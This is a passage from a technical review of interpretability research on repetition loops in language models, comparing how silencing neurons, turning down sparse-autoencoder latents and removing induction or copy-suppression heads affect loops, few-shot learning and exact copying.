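In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the late repetition neurons lowered the score only when the prompt contained examples. Silencing random late neurons raised it slightly, to 0.901. The intact model gained nothing from the examples, so this task can't show how much silencing reduces few-shot learning, only that the examples lowered the score once the repetition neurons were silenced.

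Llama-2-13B provides a better test because five examples raised its score from 0.810 to 0.942. It kept nearly all of its five-shot performance with the middle neurons silenced, which supports the proposal, but it did just as well with the late neurons silenced. The kind of loss seen with "Foo" and "Bar" may be harder to detect with familiar labels such as "Positive".

In the second task, the models translated sentences from Czech, German and Chinese into English. The table shows the change in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

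| Model and prompt | Middle: Czech | Middle: German | Middle: Chinese | Late: Czech | Late: German | Late: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no examples | −0.8 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −12.0 | −6.7 | −5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five examples | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −4.0 | −3.6 | −8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no examples | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five examples | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
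| Llama-2-13B, no examples | +1.0 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| Llama-2-13B, five examples | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.8 |

Silencing the late neurons damaged translation in Llama-3.1-8B. The largest loss was 12 points, for Czech without examples, and it fell to 4 points with five examples in the prompt. The damage was greater without examples, so the neurons must do more than help the model learn from its prompt. Doan and colleagues did not report a random control for translation, so some of this loss could come from disturbing the last layers in general.

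The damage did not appear in the other two models. Qwen2.5-7B even translated better without examples when its late neurons were silenced. Doan and colleagues write that late silencing "collapses performance entirely", which overstates the loss in Llama-3.1-8B and is wrong for the other two.

They also report that late silencing lowered BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, in 17 of 18 experiments, while middle silencing lowered it in three. But their detailed results show 11 declines for late silencing and six for middle silencing, and none of the middle declines exceeded 0.003. Middle silencing still looks safer, but by a smaller margin than the reported 17 and three suggest.

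The translations also offer little evidence that middle silencing reduces repetition. Doan and colleagues say that it did, but their closest measure is the share of two-word sequences in the output that are unique. In Llama-3.1-8B, middle silencing lowered this share by 0.003 to 0.005, which points to marginally more repetition. The share rose by 0.02 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B without examples. Late silencing in Llama-3.1-8B lowered it by up to 0.07, so an intervention that stops loops in one kind of text can make another kind more repetitive.

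### Does middle-layer silencing resolve the trade-off?

Doan and colleagues recommend silencing repetition neurons in the middle layers to reduce loops without losing in-context learning. They have good evidence that in-context learning survives on the tasks they tried. Accuracy barely changed on five tasks with meaningless labels, which are much more sensitive to a loss of few-shot learning than most benchmarks, and translation got at most slightly worse in all three models.

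The benefit of targeting the middle layers is less certain because the experiments did not compare layers at equal loop reduction. Silencing late neurons stopped up to 40% of loops, but the paper gives no figure for the middle layers and did not weaken the late intervention to match. Silencing a few late neurons might stop as many loops as silencing 250 middle ones, with similarly little harm to in-context learning. Silencing middle neurons could therefore do little harm simply because it is a weaker intervention.

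Silencing the same number of neurons doesn't make the interventions equally strong either. Most of the top-ranked repetition neurons are in the later layers, so a group of 250 from the middle layers probably includes many whose activation rises less during loops. Zeroing these may change the model's behaviour less, regardless of their role.

The experiments also left out two fifths of the model's depth, in gaps between the first and middle groups and between the middle and last. In a 32-layer model, these gaps are roughly layers 7 to 12 and 20 to 25. The second gap is especially important because the loss from silencing neurons rises from a few points in the middle group to more than 50 in some tasks in the last. This gap could contain neurons whose silencing would reduce loops further with little extra loss, or the point where the damage begins.

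The largest omission from these tests is exact copying. The classification tasks required only a label, and a good translation can use different words from the reference. A model could pass all of these tests and still misquote a contract or change a variable name. This is a particular concern because, in the kitchen sink example, activating repetition neurons made the model copy whole sentences from earlier in its text. That intervention included neurons from several layers, so it doesn't show whether neurons in the middle layers take part in copying.

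Doan and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the middle neurons do. They say their results contradict the idea that middle neurons detect repetition while late neurons reproduce it, because the late neurons mattered most for recognising patterns, but they adopt that idea in their conclusion. If middle neurons do detect repetition and later layers compensate for their absence, silencing the middle neurons could do more harm in a model that has already lost some of its induction heads. The joint experiment did not test this because it used only late neurons.

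Doan and colleagues acknowledge that setting the neurons to zero is a blunt method and suggest gradually scaling down their activations instead. That would also let researchers match loop rates across layers before comparing the damage to in-context learning. Permanent edits to individual neurons in Gemma 4 also need a copying test, because they stay in effect even when the model is not looping.

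## What is lost when repetition latents are turned down?

The main study of turning down repetition latents measured neither exact copying nor few-shot learning, so whether the intervention harms these abilities is unknown. It reduced repetition mostly on questions that call for lists, and the study gives only weak evidence that the models stayed as capable. Related work shows that removing a few latents of another kind can badly damage copying.

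### Subtracting a direction

To turn a latent down, researchers reverse the sign in the steering equation:

x′ = x − λd

As before, d is the latent's direction and λ sets the strength.

Steering subtracts the same amount at every position, whereas setting a neuron to zero removes only what that neuron was contributing and changes nothing where it was already at zero. Suppose a latent has a value of 3 during a loop and 0 in ordinary text. Subtracting 3d cancels it during the loop, but in ordinary text it pushes the activations to −3 along the direction d. The latents in a standard sparse autoencoder can't be negative, so the autoencoder has no normal way to represent this state.

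Steering can also disturb other latents. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and a typical autoencoder for it has about 16,000 directions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.2, subtracting 10 units of one also moves the activations by −2 along the other.

### The search for repetition latents

Yao and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first looked for the layers that contribute most to repetition, using eight prompts full of repeated text. One prompt gives "Time is always measured in seconds" twice, followed by "Time is always". For each layer, they measured how strongly the residual stream favoured "measured" over "limited", which breaks the pattern. They kept two layers per model, all in the last third of the network. Llama's layer 29 is in the region where silencing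 repetition neurons did the most harm to pattern recognition. The search did not extend to the middle layers, where silencing these neurons did little harm.

An induction head would also predict "measured" here, so the layer search finds places where the model continues any repeated pattern, useful or not.

Next, the researchers turned up each latent in these layers to about 1.5 to 2 times its original level, asked the model questions, and gave each answer a repeat score. Their formula can give extra weight to frequent words, but the scores in several of their examples match a simpler calculation:

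repeat score = (words that have already appeared) / (all words)

A latent counted as a repetition latent if its score reached 0.4, a threshold chosen by comparing scores with human judgements. Each search found 10 to 14 repetition latents per layer.

The score also counts repetition that an answer needs. One correct answer about the Golden Gate Bridge scores 0.167 because 7 of its 42 words are repeats, and 4 of those 7 belong to the names "Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco". The threshold can also miss real repetition. One steered answer contains "dear god please help me! I am so confused about this!" twice but scored only 0.35, and the human evaluation also classed it as not repetitive.

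Some of these latents may have little to do with repetition. Turning up a Gemma latent associated with durations made the model answer a physics question by writing "period" dozens of times. Any latent that promotes a few related words could do this if amplified enough. Turning down such a latent would suppress those words rather than the mechanism that causes loops.

### Turning the latents up and down

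Yao and colleagues used three sets of questions: requests for lists, academic questions, and simpler factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The table gives the average repeat score for the unmodified model, with all the repetition latents in one layer turned up, and with them turned down.

| Model and layer | Lists | Academic questions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 / 0.72 / 0.19 | 0.25 / 0.58 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.55 / 0.17 |
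| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 0.35 / 0.70 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.53 / 0.24 | 0.19 / 0.51 / 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 / 0.68 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.19 / 0.48 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 0.29 / 0.65 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.49 / 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 / 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.21 / 0.46 / 0.19 | 0.19 / 0.43 / 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 / 0.66 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.45 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.39 / 0.14 |

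Turning the latents up greatly increased repetition everywhere. Turning them down lowered the repetition score by 0.03 to 0.18 on lists, but by no more than 0.03 on the other questions. Yao and colleagues conclude that the method helps only when the questions already cause repetition. Scores on the other questions were already close to that of the Golden Gate Bridge answer, so they could not fall much further unless the model left out necessary words.

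The controls are weak. The researchers turned up other latents for comparison and the scores barely changed, but they had chosen those latents from the ones that scored below 0.4 in the search. They report no control for turning latents down, so subtracting random directions might also have reduced repetition on lists.

A second experiment compared turning the latents down with common decoding rules. Top-k sampling, which chooses only among the k most probable tokens, gave GPT-2 a repeat score of 0.13 on lists, the same as turning the latents down. For Gemma, the scores were 0.14 with sampling and 0.13 with the latents turned down. Turning them down had a clearer advantage for Llama, scoring 0.13 against 0.19 for sampling. The larger reductions that the paper highlights are relative to whichever decoding rule repeated most, usually beam search, which looks for the most probable whole sequence.

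### Did the models get worse?

Yao and colleagues write that turning the latents down did not harm performance, and cite the perplexity of the generated text. The table shows perplexity with greedy decoding, with top-k sampling and with the latents turned down.

| Model and questions | Greedy | Top-k | Latents turned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, lists | 8.53 | 24.37 | 17.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B, academic | 54.14 | 61.79 | 8.84 |
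| Gemma-2-2B, Natural Questions | 5.02 | 65.52 | 14.72 |
| GPT-2 small, lists | 8.70 | 30.47 | 23.14 |
| GPT-2 small, academic | 8.70 | 31.00 | 14.53 |
| GPT-2 small, Natural Questions | 7.41 | 33.16 | 22.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, lists | 16.72 | 10.46 | 10.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, academic | 14.62 | 11.89 | 11.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 4.98 | 4.93 | 3.97 |

On Natural Questions, perplexity roughly tripled for Gemma and GPT-2 compared with greedy decoding. The altered activations may have damaged the output by leading the models to choose unsuitable words. The text could also have been less predictable without being worse, since greedy decoding and loops both lower perplexity. Fewer loops probably explain only a small part of the rise, because the greedy answers to these questions contained little repetition.

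Sampling might explain more of it. Yao and colleagues don't specify which decoding rule they used with the latents turned down. If they used top-k sampling, Gemma's perplexity should be compared with 65.52, and turning the latents down lowered it greatly. Lower perplexity still would not prove that the answers improved. Perplexity on human-written text would have been a better check for general damage.

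The two experiments also give different results for Gemma on Natural Questions. After the latents are turned down, its repeat score is 0.17 or 0.19 in one experiment, depending on the layer, and 0.11 in the other. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Four example answers

Yao and colleagues examined usefulness more directly by asking Llama-3.1-8B four questions. They set the chosen latents to 0.01, a gentler intervention than subtracting a direction. They argue that this reduces repetition without erasing knowledge, and that stronger negative steering can erase it. The choice of method can matter, since *AxBench* (2025) found that setting a latent's value was, on average, worse than adding its direction at making a model write about a concept.

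One question asked for names beginning with A and listed Alice, Ann and Andrew. The unmodified model cycled through Arthur, Adam, Alan, Alex, Anthony and Andrew. With ten name-related latents turned down, it added only Anna, then asked the user to think of more. The repeat score fell from 0.62 to 0.13 because the model stopped listing names, which also cut the number of new names from five to one.

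The other answers were better. The model correctly placed the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, which the unmodified model had failed to do, and began to state a theorem that the unmodified model had only called useful. It also still located the Vatican correctly. So turning down these latents doesn't necessarily erase facts or prevent the model from reusing a familiar name. But four questions are too few to show how often it does harm, and none involved copying unfamiliar text. The latents used in these examples also don't appear in the paper's lists of repetition latents.

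An example from GPT-2 shows that less repetition doesn't guarantee a better answer. When asked for famous English songs, the unmodified model kept repeating "The Godfather". With the repetition latents turned down, one answer was more varied but credited Eminem with a song from 1975, when he was a small child.

### Names, dates and equations

The latents that Yao and colleagues found with more than one set of questions mostly relate to names, times and mathematics. In Llama, two that appeared in all three searches respond to numbers in dates and to mathematical symbols in equations. Users often need exact reuse in these areas. A contract summary must repeat the parties' names and the deadline, and a proof must keep the same symbol for the same quantity.

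The labels describe the text that activates a latent, so on their own they don't establish that turning the latents down would damage such tasks. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes latents that track a model's input from those that affect its output. A latent might respond to dates without helping the model copy them. Researchers could test this by asking a model to quote a date or reuse a variable with these latents turned down, then repeating the test with equally active, randomly chosen latents turned down instead.

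*Qwen-Scope* controlled better for subject matter in its search by comparing each repeated token's activations at its first and last occurrence in a loop, so the word itself stayed the same. Suppressing the latents it found reduced repetition in Qwen3-8B. Because these latents were also active in benign repetition, such as restating the options in a multiple-choice question, the researchers decided against training the model to suppress them. Instead, they used the loops that the latents provoked as bad examples in training. They did not test whether training the model to suppress the latents would harm normal repetition.

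### Latents that support copying

Related work shows how much copying can depend on a few latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. In the copying task, a phrase of random words appeared twice, and the model had to give the word that followed it the first time. Other tasks required the model to look up a label, apply a rule about invented words, or translate a word after seeing examples.

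The researchers set the chosen latents to zero just before the answer. They added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that its errors would not count as damage. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent for three types of autoencoder. The figures in brackets show accuracy after removing the same number of other latents with similar activity. Accuracy was 100% before removal because the tests used only questions the model had answered correctly.

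| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 95.7 (98.3) | 65.1 (95.7) | 64.3 (95.8) |
| Looking up a label | 76.5 (93.4) | 18.4 (93.6) | 19.9 (94.7) |
| Applying an invented rule | 71.3 (94.4) | 47.1 (95.7) | 17.9 (92.1) |
| Translating a word | 89.9 (98.7) | 72.9 (98.2) | 66.0 (97.5) |

Removing only four or five latents caused these losses in copying. The effect was small with the ReLU autoencoder, so a study could find little loss simply because of the autoencoder it used. With the TopK autoencoder, four of the five copying latents were also among the nine for looking up labels, so an intervention aimed at copying could easily reduce few-shot learning too.

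These are not known to be repetition latents, and layer 12 is much earlier than the layers Yao and colleagues searched. Still, Hoang and colleagues give a reason to expect that loops will be hard to separate from useful copying. Removing a copying latent usually had no consistent effect on particular words, probably because the word to be copied changed from prompt to prompt. A latent that works this way could help produce a loop in one text and a quotation in another.

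Few-shot learning can also depend on latents. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) found latents in Gemma-1 2B that encode which task the examples show. Turning them up made the model perform the task without examples. If any of these latents also strengthen repetition, suppressing them could remove information about the task.

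Yao and colleagues searched only the residual stream, so they may have missed latents that resemble induction heads. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and found hundreds of latents that each predict a particular token by induction. For example, when "black" appears again after "blackboard", one latent activates and promotes "board". The researchers suspect that such latents occur only in attention layers. Turning down the "board" latent might stop a loop on that word and leave other copying intact, but the model might then also fail to write "blackboard" when it should.

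### Side effects of steering

Mild steering often does little harm on standard benchmarks. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), mild steering of autoencoder latents lowered four models' scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, by at most 3.5 percentage points. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) also reports that MMLU scores stayed close to normal at low strengths but fell sharply as the strength increased and eventually approached zero. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports that conventional autoencoder steering improved safety scores but lowered MMLU scores.

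*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, including two methods that steer with autoencoder latents. Side effects generally grew as steering became more effective, and no activation-steering method had a stronger effect than a carefully written prompt without also causing more side effects. The experiments steered models to express a concept, not to suppress one. They measured knowledge, mathematics, fluency and instruction following, but not exact copying or the gain from worked examples, so even good results would not show what is lost when repetition latents are turned down.

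Turning down several latents together can do much more damage than turning down one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three latents linked to philosophy, wonder and statements about being an AI in Qwen3-1.7B. Recipes and instructions for changing a tyre stayed intact when any one latent was suppressed, but suppressing all three at the same setting replaced much of the content with placeholders. Random directions that altered the activations by a similar amount rarely had this effect. Yao and colleagues turned down whole groups of latents, so tests of single latents could miss the damage their method causes.

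Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that standard repetition detectors could detect no degenerate text even when word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. An intervention could therefore appear to solve the problem when it had replaced obvious loops with subtler repetition.

Some latents may be safer to steer than others. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 latents in each of four models, including the three that Yao and colleagues used. Many had inconsistent effects from one text to another or disturbed other latents. Measurements made before steering, such as how close a latent's direction lies to others, helped predict these problems. Choosing latents by these predictions reduced both problems in GPT-2, but only the disturbance to other latents in Llama, and the benefit was partial in Gemma. The same approach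 could help researchers choose which repetition latents to turn down, though the model might still need a latent with few such side effects for copying.

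## Do loops and useful copying run on the same components?

Loops and useful copying probably share some components, which would limit how selectively a fix can target loops. But the closest comparison so far also found attention heads that seem to support only certain loops. Most of the detailed evidence comes from small models, and some of it comes only from observing components, not removing them.

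### Evidence for shared components

The best evidence that loops and useful copying share components comes from Doan and colleagues, who removed the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and found that loops and pattern recognition both fell sharply. Hiraoka and Inui also found heads with the induction attention pattern operating in loops that models had produced themselves, so the pattern isn't limited to random test strings.

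A shared head can behave differently in different texts. *France or Spain or Germany or France* reports that induction heads attended to an item's earlier mention in sentences where repeating the item made sense, but not in control sentences. Some signal from earlier in the model must affect whether these heads copy. If a loop begins when that signal goes wrong, correcting it could do less harm than removing the heads.

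Heads that detect repetition may also have other uses. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) describes early-layer heads that respond when a token has already appeared in the text. It reports tests of removing these heads, using sentences with and without repeated tokens, and concludes that they do more than detect repetition.

Narrowed attention may be a sign of a loop. *LoopGuard* (2026) includes images of heads in several layers concentrating on a short repeated stretch of the model's recent output. This would fit a theory that induction heads come to dominate other heads during a loop. A model quoting a document should attend to the document instead. However, the images show selected heads on prompts designed to cause loops, and a correct copy of repetitive text might look similar.

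### Two routes to the same loop

Mahaut and Franzon tested whether loops with identical wording can arise in different ways. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences and let it write up to 300 tokens with greedy decoding. The model looped in 82% of cases. They kept the openings that led to loops as natural prompts, extending them where necessary to the point where the loop began.

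Each natural prompt had a counterpart that contained only the repeated sequence, shown twice. One sequence was about ruthenium compounds being better catalysts than iridium ones. The model wrote the same words after both prompts, so any difference inside the model had to come from the text before the loop.

The researchers then trained a map that turns each head's output into a prediction of the next token. They scored each head by how much its prediction favoured the token that would continue the loop over the most likely token that would break it. If the prediction gives the continuing token a probability of 0.40 and the alternative 0.25, the head's score is roughly +0.15. A negative score means the prediction favours the token that would break the loop.

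| Head | After a natural prompt | After a prompt that already repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 4 | Jumps at the second cycle, then fades | Stays strong, at up to 0.15 |
| Layer 9, head 9 | Jumps at the second cycle, then declines slowly | Declines faster and falls below zero |
| Layer 8, head 12 | Settles at about 0.15 | Negative |
| Layer 10, head 2 | Never above 0.05 | Reaches about 0.15 |

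The first two heads took part in both kinds of loop, while the other two each supported only one. Among the remaining heads, many slightly favoured the loop after natural prompts, and none strongly opposed it. After repetitive prompts, most scored near zero, but a few opposed the loop, with scores as low as −0.18, and this opposition grew with each cycle.

The shared heads peaked later after natural prompts than after repetitive ones. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop starts by other means and engages the heads that copy from context after about two cycles, when the text contains two identical sequences, as the repetitive prompts do. If so, suppressing those heads might stop a loop from continuing but wouldn't prevent it from starting.

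The two kinds of loop also responded differently to top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. In one example, when the prompt already repeated an advertisement for a *Mortal Kombat* download, the model kept repeating it at every setting. After the natural prompt, the model produced a loop about a different film at a p of 0.2 and an ordinary sentence at 0.6. The general result is less clear, because the paper's results section reports that loops from repetitive prompts kept their wording, but its discussion describes the wording as changing.

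These findings don't establish that the loops have separate causes. Reading a head's contribution with a trained map is not a causal test, since the map may pick up information that later layers ignore. Other heads might also compensate if one were removed, but Mahaut and Franzon did not remove any.

Neither kind of prompt involves useful copying. The repetitive prompt shows a sequence twice, but no task requires a third copy. A head that is active only after natural prompts could still be needed for quoting a document or reusing a variable name.

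The separation may also depend on model size. Pythia-70M relied on the same two heads after both kinds of prompt. Pythia-6.9B looked more like the 1.4B model, but the researchers analysed it with lower numerical precision and warn that its results are harder to interpret.

### When removing induction heads increases repetition

An independent research project on GPT-2 small found that removing the top six induction heads increased repetition, the opposite of what we would expect if copying heads sustain loops. Removing them raised the project's measure of local repetition by 0.31, while removing other heads lowered it by 0.02. In one example, the intact model continued "The capital of India is" with "home", but the altered model continued it with "India".

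Removing a single head usually made no clear difference. The increase was largest with about four induction heads removed and shrank with further removals. GPT-2 medium gave similar results. Both are small models from 2019, so the finding may not apply to current ones.

The project's measure counts repeated tokens within short stretches of text, so reusing common words can raise it even when there is no loop. The extra repetition probably isn't word-for-word copying of earlier passages. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* that GPT-2 models tend to recall earlier text in its original order, and that removing the induction heads eliminates this tendency.

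A model can loop without any copying heads. If it uses greedy decoding and looks only at the current word, then once a word recurs, everything after it must recur too. For example, a model that follows "the" with "city", "city" with "of" and "of" with "the" will write "the city of the city of" forever. A model that also uses earlier context can choose differently the second time. Removing induction heads makes a model less able to use that context, which could push a small model towards this simpler kind of loop.

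Researchers have not settled how much repetition in the training text and copying circuits each contribute to loops. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts these two explanations and notes that nobody had compared them across a broad set of independently trained models. The explanations can also overlap, because repetition in the training text affects how induction heads form.

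The GPT-2 result doesn't necessarily conflict with studies in which removing heads reduced loops. Doan and colleagues' test could not detect new loops. The GPT-2 project could detect an increase because its prompts did not have to lead to loops. Removing the same heads might end some loops and cause others, which would also fit the rebound that Doan and colleagues saw after larger removals. But removing heads does not make every model more repetitive. When Feucht and colleagues removed token induction heads from Llama-2-7B, it paraphrased text that it would otherwise have copied.

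Software can also cause loops. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B looped in 13% of outputs when it ran on code that lets researchers intervene, compared with under 1% on the usual code. The ablation did not change the rate. Studies therefore need to run the intact model on the same code as the altered one. Software is unlikely to explain the GPT-2 result, since removing other heads barely changed repetition.

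### Heads that hold copying back

Another possible explanation is that some of the removed heads were reducing repetition. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studied a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of words already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely to be the top prediction. Keeping only this behavior preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

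A copy-suppressing head can look like an induction head on the prefix-matching score. In the text "lamp river seven glass lamp river", induction heads attend to "seven" and promote it. The copy-suppressing head also attends to "seven", because the induction heads have predicted it, but lowers its probability. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about the same research, describes these as anti-induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues had observed earlier. The head in layer 10 had the highest anti-induction score of any head in GPT-2 small.

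Crosbie and Shutova ranked heads by prefix matching alone, as did Doan and colleagues. The heads they removed may therefore have included some that suppress copying, as may the six heads in the GPT-2 project. Also checking each head's effect on the logits would avoid this mistake.

When McDougall and colleagues removed three heads that copy a name, 39% of the model's compensation for the loss came from two copy-suppressing heads, which had less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues also found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models. The heads that opposed loops in Mahaut and Franzon's experiment might also work by copy suppression, but nobody has shown that they do.

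Copying and suppression can also develop at different times. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested Pythia models at different stages of training with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", but early in training the models ranked "John", the name that appears twice, higher. Pythia-160M's accuracy was only 32% at its lowest point, even as its predictions on ordinary text steadily improved.

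At that stage, some heads already copied the repeated name, but the head that would later suppress it was almost inactive. It gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention, compared with 93% at the end of training. When Dahiya and Blondin put the fully trained version of this head into the early model and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 32% to 69%. Across the three models they tested, the transplant produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring.

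This is causal evidence that a separate head can limit copying, although the evidence comes from the choice of one name and not from loops. Suppression can also be selective, because "Mary" is in the prompt too and the model still has to copy it. Removing components indiscriminately could remove this control along with the copying it was meant to stop.

Strengthening suppression is also risky. The head that McDougall and colleagues studied suppresses nearly any word the model predicts that is already in the text. Amplifying it could therefore act like a repetition penalty and make a model avoid a variable name it needs.

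### Text that should repeat

Loops and useful copying are hardest to separate when the text being copied is repetitive. Suppose a user asks a model to copy the measurements 0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0.7. After the model has written "0.5, 1.0, 0.5", the correct next number is 1.0. After "0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 1.0, 0.5", it is 0.7. Both outputs end in "1.0, 0.5", a pair that occurs twice in the source, followed first by 1.0 and then by 0.7. The model can't determine which occurrence to continue from by matching those two numbers alone.

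A longer match would solve this small example, but a long repetitive text can contain many identical stretches. The model then has to track its position in the source. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2026) calls this position-based copying, as opposed to context-based copying, which searches for matching text as induction heads do.

Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus in June 2026. They repeated a random block of four to ten letters, each "a" or "b", until the sequence was 1,000 letters long. Then they switched each letter to the other one with a fixed probability. With four-letter blocks, about 81% of the blocks stay intact when that probability is 5% (0.95⁴), and about 41% when it is 20%.

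All three models copied less accurately as more blocks stayed intact. If regular text were easier to reproduce, accuracy should have risen instead. The models may have lost their place or "corrected" the rare changed letters to fit the pattern. The test required all 1,000 letters to be right, so its scores don't distinguish these errors.

In a small model trained to copy, Wen and colleagues saw signs of both methods. Some of the model's attention went to markers around the source text, which could help it track its position. In a failed copy, the last layer attended to the correct letters but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby.

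*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found similar failures with strings of up to 3,000 letters. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 copied random strings almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of one letter. When asked to copy 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote far too many and sometimes stopped early. It returned nothing in 112 of 500 attempts to copy repetitive strings, but always gave an answer for random ones.

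The overruns show how useful copying can turn into a loop. While the model is copying the 300 letters, the correct next letter is another "b" each time. After the last one it should stop, but the text just before that point is the same as it was one letter earlier. If the model doesn't detect the end, the process that made the copy correct will keep producing the same letter.

Guo and colleagues proved that models can't avoid this if they have limited numerical precision and distance affects their attention only up to some point. Once a run of identical tokens is long enough, adding one more leaves such a model's next prediction unchanged, so a model that correctly writes the last token of the run must then write it again. Most current models represent position differently, so the proof doesn't explain their failures, although the overruns look similar.

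Better information about position can solve the problem. Guo and colleagues trained a two-layer model that records each token's distance from a marker as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. At a distance of 12, for example, the remainders are 2, 5, 1 and 12, a combination that repeats only every 5,005 positions. After training on strings of up to 2,000 letters, the model copied almost perfectly up to a length of 5,000. Its accuracy on random strings collapsed just beyond 5,005, which suggests that it was using these remainders to track position.

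Wen and colleagues gave each token a row and a column, starting a new row at every line break. A letter in the source and its copy on a later line then have columns that match or differ by a fixed amount. After training on copying, a 1.4-billion-parameter model with this design correctly copied 93% of highly repetitive strings at the 4,000-token test length, while a standard model copied none. The two models scored similarly on common-sense questions.

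A model that copies by position may depend less on induction heads, which could make loops easier to suppress. Neither study tested this by removing those heads. In such a test, counting repeated text wouldn't be enough to identify loops, because a correct copy of 300 identical letters would look like one.

### What each possibility predicts

Removing different groups of heads would help show how much loops and useful copying rely on the same components. In Pythia-1.4B, researchers could first remove heads that are active only in natural loops, such as head 12 in layer 8, and then heads that copy text on request. After each removal, they would measure how many loops start, how many existing loops continue, and how accurately the model copies unfamiliar text.

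| | Removing heads active only in natural loops | Removing heads used for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | Little effect, because these heads don't drive loops | Loops and copying both decline |
| Partly shared | Fewer loops start and copying survives, but many existing loops continue | Existing loops and copying both decline |
| Separate | Loops decline and copying survives | Copying declines and loops continue |

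If loops and useful copying depend on all the same heads, no choice of heads to suppress would stop the loops while preserving the copying, so researchers would have to change when the heads act or what information they receive. If the mechanisms are separate, researchers should be able to remove loops with very little effect on copying once they find the right heads. If the mechanisms partly overlap, researchers could remove some loops with little loss of useful copying, but each further reduction in loops would disrupt more copying than the last.

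The present evidence best fits the view that loops and useful copying share some, but not all, of their components. Loops dropped sharply when Doan and colleagues removed induction heads, which is hard to explain if the components are fully separate, unless the removed heads happened to include a separate group that drives loops. The evidence against full sharing is weaker, because it comes mainly from heads that Mahaut and Franzon observed but did not remove. The amount of overlap could also differ between models, as it seems to between Pythia-70M and Pythia-1.4B.

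## Can suppression act only while the model is looping?

Researchers can delay suppression until a model's output shows signs of a loop. In one experiment, this stopped far more loops than intervening throughout. But the same signs sometimes appear when a model is copying correctly, and the studies of these methods did not measure copying accuracy.

Permanently removing an induction head weakens copying throughout every answer. A position-based method weakens the head more as the answer gets longer, whether or not the model is looping. A loop-triggered method does nothing until the recent output looks repetitive. Hiraoka and Inui, and later Doan and colleagues, silenced neurons from the start of each loop, but they located that point in finished texts. A system in everyday use has to detect a loop during generation.

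### How far induction heads dominate the output

The main position-based method comes from Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They asked five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. The models overshot by more as the requested number rose, and some outputs ran past the length limit. The researchers argue that poor counting can't explain this, because most errors were overruns. But a model that lost count might also keep going, and with rare tokens the models often stopped too early.

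Wang and colleagues blame induction heads that overwhelm the other attention heads. To find these heads, they used a text of random tokens in which the model should copy the token that followed an earlier match. They then replaced that token with a random one, which lowers the logit of the right answer. Finally, they restored one head's original output and measured how much of the lost logit came back:

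importance = (logit with the head restored − logit in the altered text) / (logit in the original text − logit in the altered text)

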